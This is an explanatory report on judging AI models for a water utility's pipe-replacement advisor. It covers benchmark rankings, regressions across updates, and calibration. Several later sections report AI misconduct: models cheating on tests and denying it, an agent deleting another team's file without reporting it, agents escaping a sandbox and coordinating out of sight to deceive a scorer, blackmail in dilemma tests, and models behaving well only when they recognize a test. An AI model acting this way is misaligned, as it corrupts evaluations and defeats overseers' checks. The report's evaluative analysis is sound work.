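The same two models ranked the other way round on GDPx, the test with 206 tasks in 11 domains. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, October | GPT-6 Astra: 169 | Fable 5.1: 166 |
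| Epoch's own work, October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |
| GDPx, November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% | Fable 5.2: 16.4% |

Astra's 2.9-point lead on GDPx is small enough that the two models could easily be equally good at this set of tasks. If each task counts as pass or fail, both scores have a standard error of a little under 3 points. If the models' results also have a correlation of 0.5, as on many other tests, the lead is only about one standard error.

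The tests also cover different work. Specialist firms helped to write the GDPx tasks, which include chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. Epoch's tasks depend more on research judgement and on presenting results to readers. One model could well be better at the first kind of work and the other at the second. Neither test covers infrastructure planning, and Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government because they wanted to measure work in which the most advanced models are worth their price. The water company could use the two results to put both models on its shortlist, but not to choose between them.

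Safety filters also affect the GDPx scores. Both leading models sometimes refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking that leaves out these three domains and gives partial credit in law and finance. They accept that either ranking could be considered the correct one. Gemini 4 Neon scored highest in biology, which they think probably reflects its rivals' refusals rather than superior knowledge.

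The right version for a buyer depends on whether the filters would interfere with the buyer's work. For example, a request to find the weakest points in a city's water network could look like preparation for an attack. If a model refuses such requests, the buyer can't benefit from its ability to answer them.

Popularity ranks the models differently again. Neon had many admirers on social media in November, and some called it the best model in the world, while GDPx placed it sixth. Kan and colleagues, who built GDPx and so have a stake in its being right, argue that most of these commentators work on problems too easy to reveal the benchmark leaders' advantage and prefer models that are pleasant to work with. This explanation is plausible, but the commentators' experience may be more relevant to a company with fairly routine problems. Staff may also use a model less if they dislike it.

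### Work that a client would accept

Some tests give no credit for partly finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

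The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.)

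Fable 5's 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 is probably not due to luck, since it would be about 2.5 standard errors even if the models' successes were unrelated. The 2-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds (the software around the models), which may account for some of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% since the index first appeared.

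How a test gives credit strongly affects how useful its leader appears. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. A model that meets each requirement 82% of the time would meet all ten about 14% of the time. In practice, models tend to meet or miss requirements together, so the true figures would differ. But a moderate lead in partial credit can become a large lead in completed tasks, and even the leader can fail most of the time.

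Tests of economically valuable work also contain different kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* gives examples from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. In one, the AI plays an account manager preparing a price quote from a spreadsheet. In another, it writes a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. The Remote Labor Index instead includes three-dimensional design and video, so a model could lead on one benchmark and not the other.

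GDPval's examples also include a clear request and specify the type of output. At the water company, an engineer might start with only a complaint about low pressure and have to work out whether a pipe is the problem.

### When people have to use the advice

All these tests measure what an AI produces by itself, but the water company's engineers would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. A medical trial shows how much can go wrong in those two steps. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to judge what might be wrong in everyday medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

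When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than people who used their normal sources. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick out the right suggestion when a model made one.

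The three models date from 2024, so the trial doesn't show how well people would do with current ones. A newer model might ask better questions when a description is incomplete. But the trial does show that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. Users' answers were about 60 percentage points less accurate than the models' own, so a difference of a few points between two models' medical scores would be a poor guide to which would help patients more.

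A stronger model seems to give people more help in some kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for giving an AI model extra training. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

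The pilot covers only one task, and the gap between a new model and an older one may be wider than the gap between two current rivals. People in the pilot could also time the program to find out quickly whether the AI's suggestions worked. Patients in the medical scenarios had no such check. The water company's engineers would be closer to the patients' position, since they might wait years to learn whether a pipe they left in the ground should have been removed.

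## Whether a record survives a new release

A pipe the engineers leave in the ground may take ten years to burst, and by then the supplier will have replaced the advisor's model many times. A buyer who still relies on the old version's scores is assuming that the new version resembles it, or at least that the same model family (such as Claude Opus or Gemini Flash) or developer will keep doing well.

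### Negative flips

The *negative flip rate* is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. Together they determine how accuracy changes:

new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flip rate + positive flip rate

Suppose the water company tests its advisor on 100 past decisions, and the old version gets 80 right. The new version corrects 10 of the old mistakes and makes 5 new ones, so accuracy rises to 85%. But the new version is wrong on one in 16 of the decisions that the old version got right.

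The same rise in accuracy is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 15 negative flips, since the new version makes 15 mistakes in total. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, we would expect 80 × 0.15 = 12. Flips can also occur when the overall score stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This result is a good reason to consider the cheaper model, but it doesn't show that the two models get the same tasks right.

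Some flips happen without any update, because a model's answers vary between attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others. If it solves that last third half the time, two runs of the same version will show negative flips on 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 of the tasks, or about 8%. The company should therefore run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs before it attributes any flips to an update.

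### How a better model can make a worse team

People who work with an AI learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Suppose 60 of the water company's 100 decisions concern cast-iron pipes and 40 concern plastic ones. The old advisor was always right about cast iron but only half the time about plastic. The engineers noticed, so they accept its advice on cast iron and decide about the plastic pipes themselves, getting 38 of the 40 right.

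| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice on cast iron (60 decisions) | 60 | 55 |
| Right advice on plastic (40 decisions) | 20 | 30 |
| Right advice in total | 80 | 85 |
| Right decisions, if engineers check only plastic | 98 | 93 |

The update improves the advisor by 5 points but makes the team 5 points worse. This happens because the advisor's new mistakes are in cases nobody checks, while its improvements are in cases where the engineers were already ignoring its advice. A company that accepted all of the advice would have benefited from the update.

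Bansal and colleagues tested this with people who repeatedly chose to accept or reject an AI's advice about whether an object was defective. The participants' results got worse when a more accurate version of the AI made mistakes in new places, but improved when its mistakes followed the old pattern. People can learn a new pattern if they soon find out which decisions were wrong, but the water company's engineers usually would not find out that quickly.

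Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new mistakes, those the previous version did not make, during training. Using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, Bansal and colleagues found that this made updates more compatible with their predecessors, often with little loss of accuracy. A company that buys a commercial model has no control over its training, so it has to look for new mistakes itself.

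### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether various numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried non-primes, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". This suggested that neither version could really do the task and that the update had only changed the default answer. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of non-primes and reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on that test,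 so the explanation fits the June version well but the March version less well.

Similarly, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person reading the code could ignore the marks, but software that ran it automatically would have stopped working. A change in behaviour can therefore cause a buyer serious problems even if the model has lost no skill.

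The March version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's general index, and the June version scores 121.9. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the lower score may not reflect a real decline.

### Regressions in recent releases

Large falls in overall ability seem to be rare. Epoch's data, as estimated on 1 September 2026, cover six long-running lines of models: Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, Grok and the standard GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. Among models in these lines released since January 2025, the score rose in 27 of the 32 steps from one version to the next. The largest of the five falls was from 152.1 for Grok 4.20 to 149.2 for Grok 4.3 Beta, and all five were within the range of uncertainty.

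An index averages many tests, so it can rise while a model gets worse at a specific task. GPT-6 Astra's presentation in long office assignments was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 points higher on those assignments overall. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons, so the older model's work would still be preferable in more than a third of them. Astra was also much more willing to admit ignorance on a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Sol gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 92%, compared with 51% for Astra.

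With its incomplete records, the water company might care more about that last change than about anything else in the release.

### Instructions written for another model

A buyer's own adjustments may also stop working when the model changes. Many programming agents use *Skills*, which are instruction files for particular kinds of work. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public Skills for web development on 50 projects with 20 tasks each. They paired each Skill with the projects it was meant for and ran each of the 117 pairs three times on four models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 Coder 30B.

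On average, the Skills lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and increased the amount of text processed by 72% to 394%. Each model still did better with the Skill on some pairs, from 17% of them for Qwen to 36% for DeepSeek.

Whether a pair helped one model did little to predict whether it helped another, with correlations between models ranging from −0.08 to 0.12. Only 1% of pairs improved results on all four models, and 4% worsened them on all four. If the models' results were unrelated, we would expect about 1% and 6%. In the most extreme case, a Skill for working with databases raised Sonnet's success rate on one project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each.

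The models also went wrong for different reasons. Yang and Fan replaced each Skill with an irrelevant one of the same length. The irrelevant Skill hurt Sonnet nearly as much as the real one did, and hurt Qwen more, so the extra text seems to be the main problem for those two. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek were mostly unaffected by the extra text but did worse with the relevant instructions, which apparently misled them. Shorter instructions might help Sonnet and Qwen, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek need different instructions.

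Noise probably hides some agreement between the models, because it pulls correlations towards zero. Sonnet's average over the whole set varied by about 4 points between repeats, as much as the effect under study, and results for single pairs must vary more. If only 30% of the variation in each model's results reflected lasting differences between pairs, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Successive versions from one developer may also have more in common, but the study doesn't test this because its four models come from four developers.

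Even so, these results give no reason to expect that instructions tuned on one model will also help another. Yang and Fan recommend testing again whenever the Skill, the project or the model changes. If the water company has spent months refining its advisor's instructions, it should test a new model both with and without them, since they might make the new model perform worse.

### Does the leading developer stay ahead?

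A developer's track record may last even if a single version's doesn't. The table lists every model that set a new high score on Epoch's index between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. OpenAI's o1 held the lead before the first of them.

| Release | Model | Score | Developer | Did the previous leader set this record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | Google | No |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | OpenAI | No |
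| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | OpenAI | Yes |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | OpenAI | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Google | No |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | OpenAI | No |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | OpenAI | Yes |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | OpenAI | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | OpenAI | Yes |
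| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Anthropic | No |

The developer already in the lead set 6 of the 11 records. That is very few cases, and two of the six are doubtful because o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro each beat the earlier records of o3 and GPT-5 by less than half a point and are more heavily resourced variants of those models rather than new generations. Without them, the count is 4 out of 9.

OpenAI set most of the records, so it would sometimes set two in a row by chance. Shuffling the 12 record-setters from o1 onwards would produce about 6 cases of the same developer setting two records in a row, just as in the real order. So knowing who set the latest record adds little to knowing who has set the most. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days, so a buyer who switched to Google after either record would have had the leading developer's model for less than a month.

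OpenAI led for a long time, but the contest has since become closer. GPT-6 Astra retook the lead from Anthropic, but Mantell and Stewart report that by 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 had tied it at 169, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index and roughly tied with it on Epoch's.

A developer's record looks slightly more predictive when more developers are compared. Nine released models in both the year before September 2025 and the year before September 2026. If we rank them by their best model at each date, 25 of the 36 pairs of developers stayed in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.39. OpenAI fell from first to second and Anthropic rose from fifth to first. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, rose from seventh to third, while xAI fell from second to sixth. With only nine developers, a random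 order would produce a tau at least this high about one time in 11.

Scores also rose across the field. By September 2026, eight of the nine developers had a model that scored higher than GPT-5, the leader a year before. Epoch estimates that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 2-point lead equals less than two months of progress. A current model from a middling developer may well be better than last year's leader, and for a buyer who hasn't updated in a year, the model's age probably matters more than who developed it.

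Epoch estimates all of these scores together, so new test results can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. That is probably why the scores Lee gives for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are two or three points below their scores from late October. Comparing a new model's score with an old one's is safe only if both come from the same edition of the index.

### Tests that new models outgrow

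When models improve this fast, tests become too easy to tell them apart. Under Epoch's formula, two models with capabilities of 164 and 166 have expected scores of 97.1% and 97.5% on a test with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.08. If the test has 500 questions, that difference is about half the standard error of either score, so the test would often rank the weaker model first.

Mantell and Stewart describe a test based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won only 17%. It won 35% on the hardest setting of the game's sequel, but that setting is easier than the original's, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had improved.

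The evaluation organization METR has had the same difficulty with a widely cited measure of AI progress. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. To do this, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate that length.

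Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it might have barely improved on Opus 4.5 or might be able to handle tasks 13 times as long. METR's test set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

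The choice of curve also adds uncertainty. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would turn 12 hours into about 8. The same change could double the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. By May 2026, METR warned on its results page that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Adding harder tasks helps a test measure stronger models, but it also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A buyer who compared an old model's score on the old set with a new model's score on the new set would have mistaken part of this change for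 progress.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

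The new tasks are closer to what the water company needs, since deciding which pipes to replace takes judgement and nobody can check the answer automatically. But a model that has taken only the old tests has no record on the new tasks. To find out whether a new version is better at such work, someone has to give both versions the same tasks while the old one is still available.

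## Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

A test score is evidence of ability only if the model solved the tasks itself. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. Each task was to find a hidden code, and some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the code from the test's own files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results up to fivefold.

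*Reward hacking* means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the job properly. Finding these shortcuts takes some skill, so a more capable model may also be better at cheating. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

At the water company, a shortcut might be hard to notice. If an engineer asked the advisor to read the leak histories of 400 pipes, and it read 50 and guessed the rest from the pipes' ages, the report would still look complete. Asking the advisor what it did might not reveal this. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looked for cheating by five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Reading the models' written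 reasoning didn't reveal every case.

### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

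| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This order partly matches the ability rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon finished in the same order on GDPx, the test of expert work in 11 domains. The four models with published weights, which tend to be less able, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. But Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Astra on Epoch's own work, so a company that chose between the two by that result would get the one that cheats more often. As with ability, a pattern across the whole field is little help in comparing close rivals.

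Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If the range is similar for Fable 5.2, the test doesn't clearly separate Fable 5.2 from Neon.

A developer's name is a weak guide to how any one of its models behaves. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, a gap far too large to be chance, so a company that checked Neon's record and then bought the older Flash model would be badly misled. Conduct can also change quickly between versions. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

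A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee good results on other safety tests either. Gray Swan also measures resistance to *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. A buyer shouldn't assume that safe behaviour has a general factor, even if ability does.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. It also keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train on them.

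### When the conditions change

In AISI's tests, published in July 2026, the ranking of the two leading developers was reversed, with Anthropic's models cheating less often than OpenAI's. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each OpenAI figure comes from 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

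AISI tested older models than Gray Swan did, on different tasks. Either difference could explain why OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's in July and better in December.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how the evaluator looks for cheating. AISI used an AI monitor to review what each model did, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. In his own study, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The figures cover different models and count different things, but the gap is still a good reason to compare cheating rates only within a single audit.

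Harder tasks can lead models to cheat when easier ones don't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as processing data or reconstructing files, where a model could skip a check or tamper with the scoring. Models cheated more often as the chain of steps grew longer, and even those that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. Pipe replacement involves many steps, so a clean record on short tasks would give the water company only limited assurance.

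An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

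The effect also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. If the water company has one agent clean the leak records and another rank the pipes, testing each one's conduct separately may not predict how they behave together.

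In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheated together on a cybersecurity test, escaping their isolated environment and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. In Kouremetis' study, a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after receiving instructions against it. Each model had only 23 tasks, so one extra case raises its rate by more than 4 percentage points. Some of those four increases may therefore be due to chance, while the overall reduction is much better established.

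### Does training in good conduct generalize?

Developers who train a model to behave well can't cover every situation in which it might misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Anthropic models. The main test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option 22% of the time.

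The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which an AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma improved test results as much as training on dilemmas like those in the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text. These conversations were much less like the test, because the AI didn't have to act. The model trained on them also did best overall on a separate automated audit, which covered a broader range of misconduct. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

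The same limitation appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. It had been trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kinds of training. A buyer who saw only the blackmail results would have had no reason to expect this.

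In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, is giving a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues measured the effects of particular training methods on a limited set of tests.

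The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on cases like the test, and they chose to highlight the methods that generalized unusually well. Their results show that good conduct can carry over, but Lindsey's judgement suggests that a buyer shouldn't assume it has. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A model could give excellent ethical advice and still skip most of the leak histories.

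Other research suggests that fixes for misconduct can carry over to new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used during development, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems, and a new domain may produce misconduct that no benchmark covers.

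Two models can also learn the same behaviour and then apply it differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each model on documents describing different principles, then gave all the models the same training in good conduct. The models adopted different values. Identical scores on familiar cases therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

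Bad conduct can carry over too. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about more serious settings. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* supports this view with an experiment that trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious rose from 28% to 78%. The result shows that cheating can spread to higher stakes, but because the tasks all had a similar structure, it is weaker evidence about whether cheating spreads to a different kind of work.

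### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well on a test because it recognizes the test. If it always behaves well when it does so, then

measured misconduct = (1 − share of tests recognized) × misconduct when it sees no test

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't detect a test, but detects nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, would have a measured misbehavior rate of only 1%.

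*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Researchers then found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with recognizing a test. When they weakened that pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate might have been even higher without that awareness.

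Sonnet 4.5 also cheated in 0% of cases on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but the score alone can't show whether this reflects good conduct, recognition of the test or both. Kutasov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. Those models couldn't have been trained on descriptions of the test, though they might still have recognized the situation as artificial.

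Evaluators sometimes read a model's written reasoning to detect whether it has recognized a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings mean that a model could recognize a test without leaving any written sign of it, though they don't show that the newer models recognize more tests.

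A clean record can also be too short to reveal rare misconduct. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without cheating. As a rule of thumb, if an evaluator sees no misconduct in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This upper limit is 3% after 100 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

### Harmless for lack of ability

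Some models have done little harm because they weren't able to do more. The rate of harm depends on both attempts and success:

harm rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an advisor alters a leak record in 2% of its tasks to make its recommendation look better, but does it so clumsily that engineers catch 99% of the changes. Only one task in 5,000 would end with a false record in use. If the next version is just as inclined to alter records and tries as often, but engineers catch only half of the changes, the figure rises to one in 100. A company that relied on the earlier rate of harm would greatly underestimate the risk, so it should count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

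In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that misconduct by its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training in good conduct. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low-risk assessment could therefore stop applying as models become more capable, even if they behave the same on existing tests.

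The water company faces much smaller risks, but it may also be relying on limits on its AI advisor that will later be removed. An advisor that can only write reports can't order the wrong repair. If the company later connects the advisor to the purchasing system, its record of writing reports won't show how it will use that access. This is one reason to widen a system's authority in stages.

### Confidence in unfamiliar fields

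An advisor can also mislead the engineers without cheating, by sounding more certain than it should. A system is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A simple measure of overconfidence is

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 50 programming questions with 80% confidence and gets 40 right, so its overconfidence is zero. It then makes 50 decisions about pipes, again with 80% confidence, but gets only 30 right. It is now overconfident by 20 percentage points because its accuracy fell in the new domain and its confidence didn't. With 50 decisions, the standard error is about 6 or 7 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but a 5-point gap could easily be.

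An older study suggests that calibration carries over less well than the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. The estimates were partly useful on new kinds of questions but poorly calibrated. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the problem may be larger or smaller today.

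In Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6 Astra more readily declined factual questions it couldn't answer. This is encouraging, but estimating the chance that a pipe will burst is a different task, because there may be no definite answer to recall.

Good calibration is also not enough to make advice useful. If 4% of the company's pipes burst each year, an advisor that gives every pipe a 4% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the engineers decide which to replace. They need a well-calibrated advisor that also gives higher probabilities to the pipes that are more likely to burst.

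## Choosing a model for a new domain with few local tests

To find out which advisor is best on water pipes, the company can run a *local test*, an evaluation on its own tasks, graded by its own standard. Such tests are expensive because an engineer might need an hour to work out the right answer to a single task. The company may be able to afford only 100 tasks, while the candidates' public records cover many thousands of questions on other subjects. The company has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

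### Weighing the record against the local test

Suppose model A averages 5 points more than model B on public tests, and the gap between two such models varies across domains with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company gives both models the same 100 tasks. B gets 81 right and A gets 75, so B leads by 6 points, with a standard error of 4.

The usual way to combine two uncertain estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

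combined lead = (record lead / spread² + local lead / error²) / (1 / spread² + 1 / error²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the gap across domains, and the error is the standard error of the local lead. Counting B's leads as positive, the company gets (−5/100 + 6/16) / (1/100 + 1/16), so B is ahead by about 4.5 points. The standard deviation of this combined estimate is √(1 / (1/100 + 1/16)), or 3.7 points, so the estimate is 1.2 standard deviations above zero and the probability that B is the better model is about 0.89.

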